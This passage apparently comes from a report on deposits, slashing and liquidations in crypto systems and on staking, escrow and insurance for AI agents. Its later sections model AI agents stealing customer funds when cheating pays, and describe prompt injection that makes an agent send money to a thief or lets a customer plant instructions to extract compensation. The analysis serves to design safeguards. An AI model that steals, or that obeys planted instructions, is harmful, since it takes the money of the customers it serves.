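UMA's voters make their deposits in UMA's own token, so the token's price limits how much an attacker has to spend. A new oracle could instead be secured by deposits from a larger pool of money. EigenLayer, a system on Ethereum, supports restaking, in which people pledge ether that already backs an Ethereum validator, or certain other tokens, as a deposit behind additional services. These services may store data, check computations or report facts. Operators run the software, and each service sets its own conditions for slashing. According to Catenaa, UMA and Polymarket were exploring an oracle with EigenLayer in August 2025.

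EigenLayer introduced slashing in April 2025, almost two years after it began accepting deposits. An operator allocates a portion of its stake to a service, and only that service can slash that portion. EigenLayer's contracts don't check whether a slash is justified. A service may use a mathematical proof, a committee or a token vote to decide, so an operator's protection from wrongful slashing depends on how reliable the service's chosen method is.

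At first, EigenLayer destroyed whatever a service slashed. An upgrade in mid-2025 allowed services to redistribute the money instead, for example to customers who suffered a loss. Compensation makes a deposit more useful, but the deposit then resembles a hostage that the taker would like to keep, because the recipient gains from slashing. If the same people control the slashing and the receiving address, they can profit from a false accusation. EigenLayer requires a service to name the recipient when it sets up the arrangement, so operators can at least check the recipient before they join.

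### How a small loss can spread

Sharing a deposit is attractive because capital is expensive, but the same dollar can't deter two thefts at once. Suppose $100 million backs three services, and an attacker could steal $60 million from each. Each service looks safe by itself, but an attacker who robs all three gains $180 million and loses $100 million.

*Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) studies what happens when part of the deposit suddenly disappears, perhaps through a software error. For example, three validators, A, B and C, might each have a stake of 1 and secure three services that an attacker could rob of 1 each. A and B secure the first service, B and C the second, and A and C the third, and robbing a service requires all of its remaining validators. Each service has a stake of 2 protecting a value of 1, and even if all three validators conspired, they would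 gain 3 and lose 3. If C drops out, however, A and B control every service and can gain 3 for a loss of 2 by robbing all three, including the first, which C never secured.

A buffer limits the damage. Let γ be the margin by which the stake of any group of validators exceeds what they could steal together, so that γ = 0.1 means 10 per cent more. If a fraction ψ of all stake vanishes, the total loss, including the stake of everyone who then finds an attack profitable, is at most

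(1 + 1/γ)ψ.

The bound follows from comparing the network before and after the loss. Let *y* be the stake of the later attackers and *G* their gain, both as fractions of total stake. They attack only if *G* > *y*. Before the loss, they and the missing validators could have carried out the same attacks together, so the buffer guaranteed that ψ + *y* ≥ (1 + γ)*G*. Since *G* > *y*, this gives ψ + *y* > (1 + γ)*y*, so *y* < ψ/γ. Adding the original loss ψ gives the bound.

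With a 10 per cent buffer, losing 0.1 per cent of the stake can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1 per cent. Other buffers give the following limits for the same initial loss.

| Buffer (γ) | Largest total loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 0.2% |

The bound covers chains of attacks in which each attack makes the next possible. Durvasula and Roughgarden also proved that the bound cannot be tightened, because losses in some networks come arbitrarily close to it. It still allows heavy total losses when the initial loss is large. With a 10 per cent buffer, a bug that takes 5 per cent of the stake could lead to a total loss of up to 55 per cent.

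Using the formula also requires knowing how much an attacker could steal from every service and every combination of services. Durvasula and Roughgarden take these amounts as given and say that estimating them is an open problem. For a service that judges disputes about AI agents, the amount would change with every new case. A cautious service can try to rely only on validators that work for nobody else, but it still needs a buffer against attacks that include outsiders.

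Pooling deposits can be safer than keeping them apart. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) reports cases in which a combined network withstood losses better than two separate ones with the same total stake, and finds that an intermediate degree of sharing was the most robust. EigenLayer's 2025 design avoids part of the problem by giving each service its own portion of the stake to slash. But ether that also backs an Ethereum validator remains exposed to Ethereum's penalties, and one bug in an operator's systems can still cause it to fail several services at once.

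### Forks for EIGEN, and services for agents

Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenLayer, published a plan in 2024 for penalising faults that any reasonable observer would recognise but that code can't prove, such as an oracle reporting the price of a bitcoin as one dollar. A challenger would post a bond and fork a token called EIGEN, creating a version without the offenders' stakes. Users and exchanges would then decide which version to accept. People who only hold or trade EIGEN would not have to follow each dispute, because operators would stake a separate form of the token.

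Such a fork would make Miller's bribe far more expensive, since voters who took it could lose everything they had staked. The fork depends on people broadly agreeing that a fault occurred, as they would about the one-dollar bitcoin but not about the Iran agreement. When EigenLayer launched slashing in 2025, forks were still only planned.

In 2025 the company released early versions of two services for AI agents: EigenAI, which runs language models in a way that others can repeat exactly, and EigenCompute, which runs an agent's code on trusted hardware. It planned to add slashable deposits behind those runs later, along with EigenVerify, a service for settling disputes that may need human judgement. The two released services can show that an agent ran the promised code, but the customer with forty useless pages cannot use them to claim against the operator's deposit.

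## Lending protocols: collateral seized on a wrong price

Crypto lending relies on comparing two prices, which a program can easily do. A lending protocol is a set of smart contracts that lends tokens from a common pool and holds each borrower's collateral, the assets that secure the loan. When the reported value of the collateral falls too close to the debt, the protocol allows liquidation, which lets outsiders repay some of the debt and take collateral in return.

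A borrower who has kept every promise can still lose collateral because the market moved, so liquidation is not a punishment for wrongdoing. But liquidations are probably the largest record of programs seizing property on a trigger, without a hearing and often within seconds. In *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) counted 28,138 liquidations at four Ethereum lenders in two years, with proceeds of $807 million. By comparison, Ethereum has slashed fewer than 600 validators.

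Protocols do occasionally use liquidation against a wrongdoer. According to Parameter's *aave executes liquidation of kelp dao exploiters holdings in 293m recovery mission*, the lender Aave liquidated the positions of someone who had exploited another project, Kelp DAO, and the assets went to a recovery fund.

### When a borrower loses the collateral

Lenders on a blockchain usually don't know who the borrowers are and can't sue them, so they lend less than the collateral is worth. Each type of collateral has a liquidation threshold, the share of its value that counts towards the loan. The protocol divides that amount by the debt to get the health factor:

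health factor = (collateral value × threshold) / debt.

A loan's health factor is the value of its collateral multiplied by the liquidation threshold, divided by the debt. If it falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan. Suppose a borrower has $200,000 of ether as collateral, the threshold is 80 per cent and the debt is $150,000. The health factor is 160,000/150,000, or 1.07, so the loan is safe. If the oracle then reports a price for ether that is 10 per cent too low, the collateral appears to be worth $180,000 and the health factor drops to 144,000/150,000, or 0.96. A liquidator can now seize collateral even though neither the market price of ether nor the debt has changed.

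If the protocol lets a liquidator repay half the debt and adds a 5 per cent bonus, the liquidator pays $75,000 and takes ether that the protocol values at $78,750. At the correct price, that ether is worth $87,500. The borrower loses $12,500, a quarter of the $50,000 by which the collateral exceeded the debt. The bonus accounts for a third of the loss and the wrong price for the rest.

Liquidation can take too much collateral even when the price is correct. If ether had really fallen by 10 per cent, repaying $37,500 would have brought the health factor back to 1, but the liquidator could repay twice that. Qin and colleagues found that real protocols also sold more collateral than necessary, at the borrowers' expense.

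Anyone may act as a liquidator, but *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) notes that specialised bots carry out most liquidations. Competition among them is intense, and in the data from Qin and colleagues, 74 per cent of liquidations paid an above-average transaction fee. Rollups struggle to pay people to look for rare false claims, whereas lending bots find loans that are profitable to liquidate often enough to keep running. But a liquidator earns at least as much from a wrong price as from a right one, and so has no reason to wait for a correction.

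Borrowers can protect themselves from false triggers by borrowing less. A loan with health factor *h* avoids liquidation if its collateral is underpriced by less than 1 − 1/*h*, which is about 6 per cent in the example. The borrower would have to owe no more than $144,000 to withstand a 10 per cent error, and no more than $112,000 to withstand a 30 per cent error. Extra collateral would not prevent a false trigger for a validator whose software has a bug or an AI operator whose chip rounds differently.

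### Ether sold for almost nothing

In March 2020, network congestion caused the worst losses at MakerDAO, which lends dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. MakerDAO auctioned borrowers' collateral. Bidders first competed to repay more of the debt in exchange for all the collateral. Once a bid covered the whole debt, they competed to accept less collateral, and the borrower got back the rest. A lone bidder could therefore win all the collateral by repaying almost none of the debt.

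On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost more than half its value and a rush of transactions clogged Ethereum. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) says that about four bidders were running bots. The bot run by the Maker Foundation, which supported the project, couldn't bid for several hours, and another bidder ran out of dai. Two others bid barely above zero and won some of the 4,447 auctions because nobody outbid them. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* estimates that these winners got more than $8 million of ether essentially for free. MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether anyone had planned it as an attack.

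Most of these seizures were triggered correctly, because the collateral had lost too much value. The oracles were late, but MakerDAO argues that this helped borrowers by giving them more time to add collateral. The borrowers should have received the money left over after a proper sale had repaid their debts. A community member quoted in The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) put the loss of this surplus at up to $2.5 million. Glassnode's figure of $8 million is compatible with this, because most of that money would have gone towards the debts.

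The failed auctions also left MakerDAO about 5.4 million dai short. To cover the shortfall, it created 20,980 new units of MKR, its voting token, and sold them for 5.3 million dai. This diluted existing MKR holders, who later had to decide whether to compensate the borrowers as well. Only 38 holders voted, and 65 per cent of the votes were against compensation. The voters had a financial interest in the outcome, since they had already paid for the shortfall and might have had to pay again. Investors had meanwhile sued the Maker Foundation and affiliated companies for more than $28 million, alleging that the foundation had misrepresented the risks.

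### A dollar that cost $1.30

Compound, another lender, seized collateral because of misleading price data, whereas MakerDAO's problem was finding buyers. Compound took its prices from the exchange Coinbase Pro, where dai briefly rose by 30 per cent on 26 November 2020, so borrowers who owed dai appeared to owe 30 per cent more. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) reported $88.4 million of liquidations and quoted Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, as saying they affected 124 users.

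Compound checked Coinbase's price against a second source, an average from Uniswap, which is an exchange run by smart contracts. It allowed a difference of 20 per cent. But Bitpush reports that the price of dai was also inflated on Uniswap, while it stayed relatively stable on Kraken and Bitfinex.

Leshner wrote that the "protocol and price feed performed as designed", according to CryptoGlobe's *103 million liquidated on defi protocol compound after dai price rise* (2020). He had a point, because people really had traded at that price. But liquidation is meant for loans that the collateral may soon fail to cover, and a short spike on two markets was poor evidence of that, so for most of these borrowers it was a false trigger. The cause of the spike is unclear, but conference slides published by the Bank for International Settlements list deliberate manipulation and a temporary fall in bitcoin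 as possible causes.

Compound's token holders at first voted 681,290 to 212,952 against compensating the borrowers, as FXStreet's *Compound's compensation plan for liquidated users fails to reach consensus* reported. Ten months after the spike, they voted about 1.68 million to 103,000 in favour of Compound's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021), which proposed paying 6.8 million dai from a reserve of 16.4 million.

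The payment refunded the 8 per cent liquidation penalty on the 85.2 million dai that liquidators had repaid. For a loan liquidated when dai peaked at $1.30, it covered only about a fifth of the loss. The liquidator would have received about $1.40 of collateral ($1.30 × 1.08) for each dai repaid. If dai was really worth a dollar, the borrower lost 40 cents per dai and got 8 cents back. On these figures, all the borrowers together lost at most $34 million, so the $46 million that CryptoGlobe says one user lost must be the amount liquidated.

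### An error in a safeguard

A wrong parameter caused Aave's false liquidations in March 2026, although the market data were correct. The liquidations involved wstETH, a token backed by staked ether that slowly gains value against ether as staking rewards accumulate. Aave caps the exchange rate it accepts for this token, because a thief who inflated the rate could borrow more than the collateral was worth. The cap starts from a stored exchange rate and rises at a fixed pace from the date recorded with that rate.

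Chaos Labs, which manages risk settings for Aave, explained the failure in its *Post-Mortem* on the wstETH exchange rate (2026). The stored rate was 1.1572, and the company's software calculated that it should be 1.2282, the true rate a week earlier. But the contract allowed an increase of only 3 per cent every three days, so it stored 1.1919. It had no such limit on the date, so it stored the date from a week earlier. The formula added a week's growth to a rate that was too low and produced a cap of 1.1939. The true rate was about 1.23, so Aave undervalued the token by 2.85 per cent.

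Such a small error mattered because some borrowers had borrowed almost as much as the rules allowed. Liquidators took collateral from 34 accounts in liquidations totalling about 10,938 wstETH, or $26 million. *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), by LlamaRisk, another risk adviser to Aave, counted 47 liquidations in two minutes, but people took more than four hours to correct the price. LlamaRisk estimated the borrowers' losses at $1.03 million, about three quarters from the wrong price and the rest from liquidation bonuses. It later deferred to Chaos Labs's account of the incident, which gives a similar split.

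An automated agent had made the change. LlamaRisk reported that this was the agent's first update, about two hours after Aave's governance authorised it. In its reply to the post-mortem, LlamaRisk argued that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the error. It also asked for the power to co-sign such changes, so it had something to gain from the criticism. Chaos Labs answered in the same discussion that the error could arise only because nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year. Even if so, comparing the new cap with the current exchange rate would have caught the error. Chaos Labs has promised to add this check.

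### How one forced sale causes another

Liquidators often sell the collateral they receive, because they need the money to repay the next loan. Their sales lower the price, which can push more loans below the threshold. Suppose each dollar of forced sales causes *m* dollars of further sales on average. If *m* is below 1, an initial $10 million of sales grows to $10/(1 − *m*) million, which is $20 million when *m* is 0.5 and $100 million when *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the sales continue until buyers return or no vulnerable loans remain.

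The value of *m* depends on how far a sale moves the price and how many loans are close to the threshold. Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020) found in *Liquidations* that a price change of only 3 per cent could expose more than $10 million to liquidation on Compound. Qin and colleagues calculated that a 43 per cent fall in ether would expose $1.07 billion of collateral to liquidation on MakerDAO.

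Liquidators must also obtain the token that borrowers owe, which can push its price up. In March 2020, a shortage of dai drove its price as high as $1.126, making it more expensive for borrowers to rescue their loans and for bidders to take part in auctions. Forced sales after a mistaken price report may also lower the real price, which can make the report true.

The largest wave of liquidations so far came on 10 October 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) puts the total at more than $19 billion in 24 hours, including futures and other leveraged positions. Futures traders post collateral for bets on prices, and an exchange closes losing bets much as a lending protocol liquidates loans.

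When losing traders' collateral can't cover their losses, some exchanges also close winning traders' positions, which is called auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found that the exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of winning positions this way that day. The traders who held them had done nothing wrong and had posted enough collateral, but they lost positions they might have wanted to keep.

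Only part of the damage came from liquidations setting off one another. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the chain reaction as subcritical, meaning that *m* was below 1. Its detailed trading records begin in May 2025, so it could measure the process directly only for the October cascade, one of the seven it covers. Such a chain reaction dies out by itself but can still multiply the original shock several times.

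The crash also came with little warning. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) looked for a statistical pattern in prices that sometimes precedes a sudden collapse and found it in only 4 of 39 versions of the test. A circuit breaker, which stops trading or liquidation when something looks abnormal, would probably have had to react to the crash itself.

### What each safeguard costs

Better price data could have helped Compound's borrowers, but not MakerDAO's, who needed more bidders, or Aave's, who needed someone to test a setting. Even for Compound, two more sources might not have been enough. If Coinbase and Uniswap showed $1.30 while Kraken and Bitfinex showed $1, the median of the four would have been $1.15, still high enough to liquidate many loans. A fifth source at $1 would have brought the median down to $1. But every added source can freeze or fall behind in a real crash, and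 waiting for sources to agree leaves lenders exposed.

Averaging prices over time reduces the effect of short spikes. A five-minute jump of 30 per cent raises a half-hour average by only 5 per cent. But the average would also be down only 5 per cent five minutes after a real fall of 30 per cent, so lenders would be relying on collateral worth much less than the average showed. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* warns that averages may react too slowly in events like the collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens. It also finds that trading fees on automated exchanges deter people from briefly moving a price to cause liquidations, though ordinary traders pay those fees too.

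Limits on price movements have a similar drawback. If a protocol let its reported price fall by at most 5 per cent an hour, it would take 14 hours to reflect a price that had halved. Some Aave users asked for a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after a suspicious fall in the reported exchange rate. Chaos Labs replied that this could defeat the cap on the reported rate, which must sometimes hold that rate below the live one to reject a manipulated price. Chaos Labs was discussing other ways to limit the damage from a mistaken update.

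A grace period gives borrowers time to add collateral or point out an error, but it also protects borrowers who can no longer cover their debts. In the earlier example, liquidation becomes possible when the collateral falls to $187,500. The table shows what happens if the protocol waits while the price keeps falling, and a liquidator then buys as much collateral as the debt allows, with the same 5 per cent bonus.

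| Further fall while the protocol waits | Value of the collateral | Lenders' loss on the $150,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $168,750 | none |
| 16% | $157,500 | none |
| 30% | $131,250 | $25,000 |
| 50% | $93,750 | $60,714 |
| 58% | $78,750 | $75,000 |

The last row is plausible. Inverse Finance's *october 10th stress test firm performance analysis* describes a price that fell 58 per cent in eight minutes during the October 2025 crash. Liquidators and price updates couldn't keep up, which left the lender with bad debt even without a deliberate pause. The hour that MakerDAO gave borrowers to respond in March 2020 would have been far too long in the October 2025 market.

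Unlike a borrower's collateral, a penalty deposit doesn't usually lose value while people investigate. If an AI agent's deployer has posted $10,000, a program can freeze the money immediately and take it a week later, after a hearing. The wait costs the deployer some interest but doesn't reduce what a victim can recover. So the main reason for seizing a borrower's collateral within seconds doesn't apply to a penalty deposit, unless the deposit is in a volatile token or the harm is still growing.

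Better auctions can reduce the damage from a seizure without delaying it for long. Crowdfund Insider reports that, immediately after the March 2020 crash, MakerDAO gained the power to suspend auctions and liquidations. It also mentions a proposal to restart any auction that lacks at least three active bids and two bidders. However, one person could meet the two-bidder requirement by bidding from two addresses, and each restart in a falling market may bring a lower price.

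A reserve fund can repay victims after the other safeguards fail, but somebody has to finance it and decide who qualifies. Aave's plan came much sooner than Compound's. The day after the error, *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (TokenLogic, 2026) proposed refunding about 513 ETH from Aave's treasury. The expected net cost later fell to 317 ETH because money was recovered from liquidation fees and from traders and block builders who had profited.

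Chaos Labs contributed none of that money, although it had accepted responsibility for operating the oracle. A commenter on the proposal supported the refund but objected that service providers would have no financial reason to test their work if the treasury always paid for their mistakes. He wanted the responsible provider to repay Aave, if necessary through deductions from its future fees.

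## Markets for AI agents: escrow, stakes and underwriting

The automated agent that mispriced Aave's collateral had no deposit behind it, so Aave's treasury paid for the mistake. Similarly, customers who hire an agent usually pay the fee in advance and bear any loss the agent causes, according to *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Since 2025, several groups have published standards that would let agents check each other's records, hold payments in escrow and post deposits. The payment standard is already in use, but the schemes that would put an agent's own money at risk exist mainly as drafts, models and simulations.

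### How one agent pays another

A travel company's agent that needs current exchange rates can buy them through x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025 and named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent requests the data from a seller's server, which replies with that code and a price. The agent then repeats its request with a signed payment attached, typically in a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of a dollar. The server checks and collects the payment, either itself or through an intermediary, and sends the data.

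Hua and colleagues point out that the x402 payment protocol moves money but cannot hold it until somebody has checked the goods. If an agent buys rate data that turns out to be wrong, it has already paid. This hardly matters for a purchase of a few cents, but the agent needs to know more about the seller before spending $500.

Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard from August 2025 that offers three public registries for AI agents. The identity registry gives each agent a unique token, linked to a card that lists what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry holds customers' ratings and comments but sets no formula for combining them, so two marketplaces can give the same agent different scores. The validation registry lets third parties attach evidence about an agent, such as a proof that it ran the promised model.

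None of these registries holds deposits. A validation service can add stakes and slashing, but its rules have to specify how large the deposit is, which faults lead to slashing, who judges them and who receives the money. The identity token identifies only a registry entry, so it doesn't stop an owner from starting again under a new name.

A later draft standard, ERC-8183 (February 2026), adds escrow. A customer funds a job, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator either releases the payment or refunds it. If a $500 market report is useless, the customer gets the $500 back and the provider isn't paid. But escrow doesn't help a customer who gives an agent $50,000 to invest, because the agent needs that money before anyone can judge the result.

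### Two pots of money

Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard to cover both cases. It keeps the fee separate from the principal, which is the customer's money that the agent has to handle. Three of the seven authors have a commercial interest in the standard's adoption because they work at t54, which publishes its code, or at Virtuals, which has its own protocol for agent commerce.

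In their example, Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. His assistant, also an agent, offers a fee of 50 cents, but the provider asks for $2 and the assistant agrees. Both sign a hash of the terms, a short code computed from the text, so that neither can later substitute a different version. The assistant locks the $2 in escrow.

The provider then asks an underwriter, a firm that takes on risks in return for a premium, to cover the $10. The underwriter agrees for 20 cents if the provider locks up $1 as collateral. Once both have paid, the provider receives the $10, changes it at a bank and submits the bank's receipt. An evaluator compares the receipt with the terms. If they match, the provider gets its fee and its collateral back. If the job fails in a way that the policy covers, Andy gets his $2 back and claims his loss up to a limit. The provider's collateral goes towards the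 claim and the underwriter pays the rest.

Every job moves from request to negotiation, transaction, evaluation and closure, or ends early in cancellation. The principal has its own sequence within the transaction stage:

| State | What moves the job on | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriting review | The underwriter approves and names its terms | Andy accepts the whole risk, or the job ends |
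| Premium due | Andy pays | Andy accepts the whole risk, or the job ends |
| Collateral due | The provider locks its collateral | Andy accepts the whole risk, or the job ends |
| Approval | The assistant signs, and so does either Andy or the underwriter | The $10 stays where it is |
| Execution | The provider submits its receipt | Evaluation cannot begin |

The written rules' formal test for whether cover exists requires the underwriter's approval and the premium, but not collateral. In the rules' sequence of states, however, cover ends if the provider refuses to post collateral. A programmer who implemented only the formal test would leave the underwriter insuring the job without security.

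The collateral also does little to prevent theft. A provider that keeps the $10 loses $1 of collateral and a $2 fee. The underwriter loses $9, so a 20-cent premium covers such losses only if they occur in fewer than one job in 45. The underwriter therefore has to judge in advance which providers will fail.

### What the simulation assumes

Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs in which agents handled customers' money. The median job involved about $55 and the mean was about $112. Providers failed 15 per cent of the time on average, some much more often than others. For a job worth *M*, the underwriter estimated the chance of failure, *r*, and demanded collateral equal to a share *s* of the job's value, which rose steeply with *r*. Its premium was

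*r*(1 − *s*)*M*(1 + λ),

where λ, the loading, pays for its costs, capital and profit.

On a $100 job with a 15 per cent risk and $30 of collateral, the expected loss not covered by the collateral is $10.50. With a loading of 20 per cent, the premium is $12.60. A customer who knows the risk buys insurance at that price because he expects to lose $15 without it. With a loading of 60 per cent, the premium is $16.80 and he declines.

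Customers' losses fell by 61 per cent when the underwriter charged the fair premium and by 24 per cent when it charged double. Doubling the premium also cut the share of jobs covered from 44.6 to 12.6 per cent. The larger reduction therefore requires an underwriter that charges nothing for its capital or work. Such an underwriter breaks even on average, but in this run it finished 1,412 in debt. The loss figures also exclude premiums. At the fair price, customers as a group pay about as much in premiums as they get back from the underwriter, so their net gain on covered jobs comes from the providers' collateral.

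In the simulation, collateral also prevented roughly 15 to 20 per cent of failures, though individual runs ranged from 12 to 23 per cent. This result follows from assumptions about refusals. A provider agrees to post a negligible deposit 90 per cent of the time, and a deposit equal to the job's full value 10 per cent of the time. If it refuses, half of customers cancel. The chance of cancellation is therefore 5 per cent plus 40 per cent of *s*, where *s* is the deposit as a share of the job's value. Preventing 15 to 20 per cent of failures thus requires an average *s* of about 25 to 38 per cent on the jobs that would have failed. Jobs that would have succeeded are cancelled just as often at the same level of collateral.

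This simulation shows how many jobs disappear if providers dislike posting collateral. It can't show whether collateral makes them more careful or honest, because a simulated provider is equally likely to fail however much it posts.

The headline range further assumes that the underwriter knows every provider's true risk. Hua and colleagues model its mistakes with a false-alarm rate *u* and a miss rate *w*, so that a provider with a true risk *p* appears to have a risk of

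*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*u*.

If every failure is detected but the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent, a provider that fails 2 per cent of the time appears to fail 21.6 per cent of the time, and one that fails 30 per cent of the time appears to fail 44 per cent of the time. The first provider's apparent risk is about eleven times its true risk, while the second's is less than one and a half times. False alarms therefore raise collateral most sharply for the most reliable providers.

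Missed risks have the opposite effect. An underwriter that misses every risk and raises no false alarms charges no premium. With such an underwriter, 82 per cent of jobs had cover, and the underwriter ended up 67,483 in debt. Customers' losses fell by as much as 91 per cent in this part of the test, but only because the simulation assumes that a bankrupt underwriter still pays. The figures for prevented failures also conflict, since the text gives about 19 per cent as the highest value but then reports 40 to 42 per cent for other settings.

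Hua and colleagues consider risk estimation the main obstacle, and leave open how to set collateral when detectors make mistakes and participants behave strategically. The simulated customers judge a provider by its last hundred jobs, so a strategic provider could build a perfect record by completing a hundred small jobs honestly, then steal from the next large one.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

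The full model by Gatta and colleagues also counts the future fees an agent gives up by stealing. In the model, an agent's business depends on both its score and the length of its record, since a perfect score from three customers attracts little work.

The formulas are simplest if reputation changes so slowly that an honest agent keeps handling the same amount, *v*, in every period. As before, θ is the share of that money it can steal, *f* its fee, κ the stake as a share of the money and *a* the cost of capital. Let β be the present value of a dollar earned next period. Staying honest for ever is worth

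(*f* − *a*κ)*v* / (1 − β).

An agent that steals once, pays *R* to start again and then works honestly under a new identity with business *v*₀ gets

(θ − κ)*v* − *R* + β(*f* − *a*κ)*v*₀ / (1 − β).

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, *a* = 0.03 and β = 0.9 in their numerical work. If the most successful agent handles $1 million per period, a restart costs $50,000 on their scale and a new identity begins with $10,000 of business.

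| | No stake | 8% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | $600,000 | $576,000 |
| Theft, less the forfeited stake | $700,000 | $620,000 |
| Cost of restarting | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Later fees under the new identity | $5,400 | $5,184 |
| Total value of cheating | $655,400 | $575,184 |

Without a stake, the agent gains $55,400 by cheating. An agent with $300,000 of business would stay honest, because it would make $180,000 honestly and only $165,400 by cheating. Cheating becomes more profitable than honesty once an agent has more than about $446,000 of business. A customer who looks for the best-established agent may therefore choose the one with the most to gain from theft.

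A stake of 8 per cent is just enough to keep the largest agent honest. If the agent cared only about the current period, the stake would have to be about 61 per cent, so most of the deterrence comes from the risk of losing future fees. The necessary stake is sensitive to the discount factor β, rising to 41 per cent at β = 0.8 and falling to zero at β = 0.95. For agents built on language models, β may be closer to 0.8 if a better model can take their customers within months.

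Another problem is that agents can easily take new identities. If restarting is free, the $1 million agent needs a stake of about 21 per cent, but a newcomer with $10,000 of business needs 66 per cent because it has no reputation to lose. A single percentage for everyone would either be too low to deter newcomers from stealing or tie up far more of an established agent's capital than necessary.

A marketplace operator can also decide whether an agent that cheats keeps its identity. If it does, its score falls but its long record survives, whereas a forced restart under a new identity erases both. Gatta and colleagues show that, other things being equal, losing more of the old reputation makes cheating less attractive. In their numerical solutions, forced restarts generally reduced the range of reputations at which agents cheated. Removing a cheating agent from the registry is therefore a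 stronger penalty than a bad review, provided its old record had some value.

### The price of honesty

Honest agents pay for the stake in every period. In the example, an 8 per cent stake costs 4 per cent of the fee, and the 66 per cent stake needed for newcomers would cost a third of it. Stakes also make each additional dollar of business less profitable, so an agent gains less from the good ratings that attract business and has less reason to spend money on quality. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that never cheat, a higher stake never increases the best level of effort and may lower it.

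A larger stake can even increase the temptation to cheat, because a thief loses the stake once, while an honest agent pays for the capital indefinitely. If *a* is greater than 1 − β, the total cost of that capital exceeds the stake, and a larger stake may reduce a busy agent's advantage from honesty. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the simplified case, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat, provided the cost of capital is lower than the fee. With a fee of 2 per cent, a capital cost of 3 per cent and a stake of 70 per cent, the agent would lose money on every honest job. They leave such cases to later work.

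One proposal is to reduce the burden of staking by paying interest on stakes or by requiring assets that have few other uses, such as tokens that are hard to sell. Interest preserves the penalty, but a hard-to-sell token may weaken it if the owner values the token little.

### A fuller design, with very small stakes

*AgentCity* combines stakes with verification, reputation and human judges. Agents vote on how to divide up a project, software turns the result into smart contracts, and other agents bid for the tasks. Each agent has a registered human owner who bears its penalties. Before anyone judges the work, the agent must file a hash of its activity log so that it can't rewrite the log later. A detector can freeze an agent that departs from its usual behaviour. Software checks outputs that have an exact answer, several agents repeat valuable tasks, and people decide contested cases.

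An agent locks 1,000 units, about $2.50, while it is registered. It also locks 150 to 2,000 units (38 cents to $5) for each task, depending on the risk. It loses 50 units for missing a deadline, 100 for failing after a freeze, 500 for running code that doesn't match what it registered, and the whole task stake for causing a project to be abandoned. The penalty for mismatched code is more than three times the stake on a low-risk task.

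The design in *AgentCity* assumes an 80.5 per cent chance of catching a cheat, who then loses about a third of the stake. On a low-risk task with a stake of 150 units, the expected penalty is therefore 150 × 0.805 × 0.33, or about 40 units. This is worth 10 cents, so the stake deters only thefts of less than that. The paper describes these amounts as illustrations for a prototype.

Under the same assumptions, a $100,000 project would need a stake of about $376,000. Taking the entire stake instead of a third would reduce this to $124,000 with the same deterrent effect, because the agent would still lose $124,000 when caught. The larger stake would leave $252,000 to take after a second offence, but at 1 per cent a month, keeping that extra money locked up would cost the agent $2,520 a month.

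When *AgentCity* appeared in April 2026, there was no evidence yet of how agents respond to any of this. The main experiment, with 200 agents over 200 rounds and 40 runs, was still running on a test network after small pilots with simulated contracts. The paper also projects that the design's treasury, which collects fees and penalties and funds insurance among other things, would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700 unless people adjusted the settings.

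### An agent that obeys a stranger

An outsider can also cause a fault through hidden instructions, like those on the web page that told the database agent to delete customer records. This is called prompt injection, and the calculations so far leave it out because they treat cheating as the agent's choice. *AgentCity* cites the Agent Security Bench, a 2025 test in which attacks on agents succeeded up to 84.3 per cent of the time. Newer models may resist better, but even a low success rate matters if an attacker can try thousands of agents.

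Suppose Andy's job involves $10,000, the provider posts $1,000 of collateral, and a hidden instruction makes the provider send the $10,000 to a thief. If the policy covers hijacked agents, the provider loses its fee and collateral, the underwriter pays $9,000, and Andy loses only his premium. Without cover, Andy gets his fee back but loses the $10,000. In both cases, the thief has no deposit to lose.

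The provider's penalty would be a false trigger under a rule against theft, because the provider didn't steal anything, but not under a rule that providers must keep customers' money safe. The second rule gives the deployer a reason to limit where the agent can send money, and a program can apply it without working out why the agent acted. But it also punishes a deployer who took every reasonable precaution.

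An injected instruction could instead make the customer's own assistant accept a worthless service at an inflated price. If the seller delivers exactly what the agreement specifies, the evaluator passes the job and the customer bears the loss. Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent record what a user has authorised an agent to buy, so they can stop purchases outside those limits. If a bad purchase falls within the limits, the same record supports the seller because it shows that the user authorised the agent to make it.

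A dishonest customer could also plant the instruction in files he supplies, wait for the provider to fail and claim compensation. The provider would lose its collateral and the underwriter would pay the rest, unless the evaluator traced the instruction to the customer. To do that, the evaluator has to see what the agent read as well as what it did, so a bank receipt alone wouldn't be enough.

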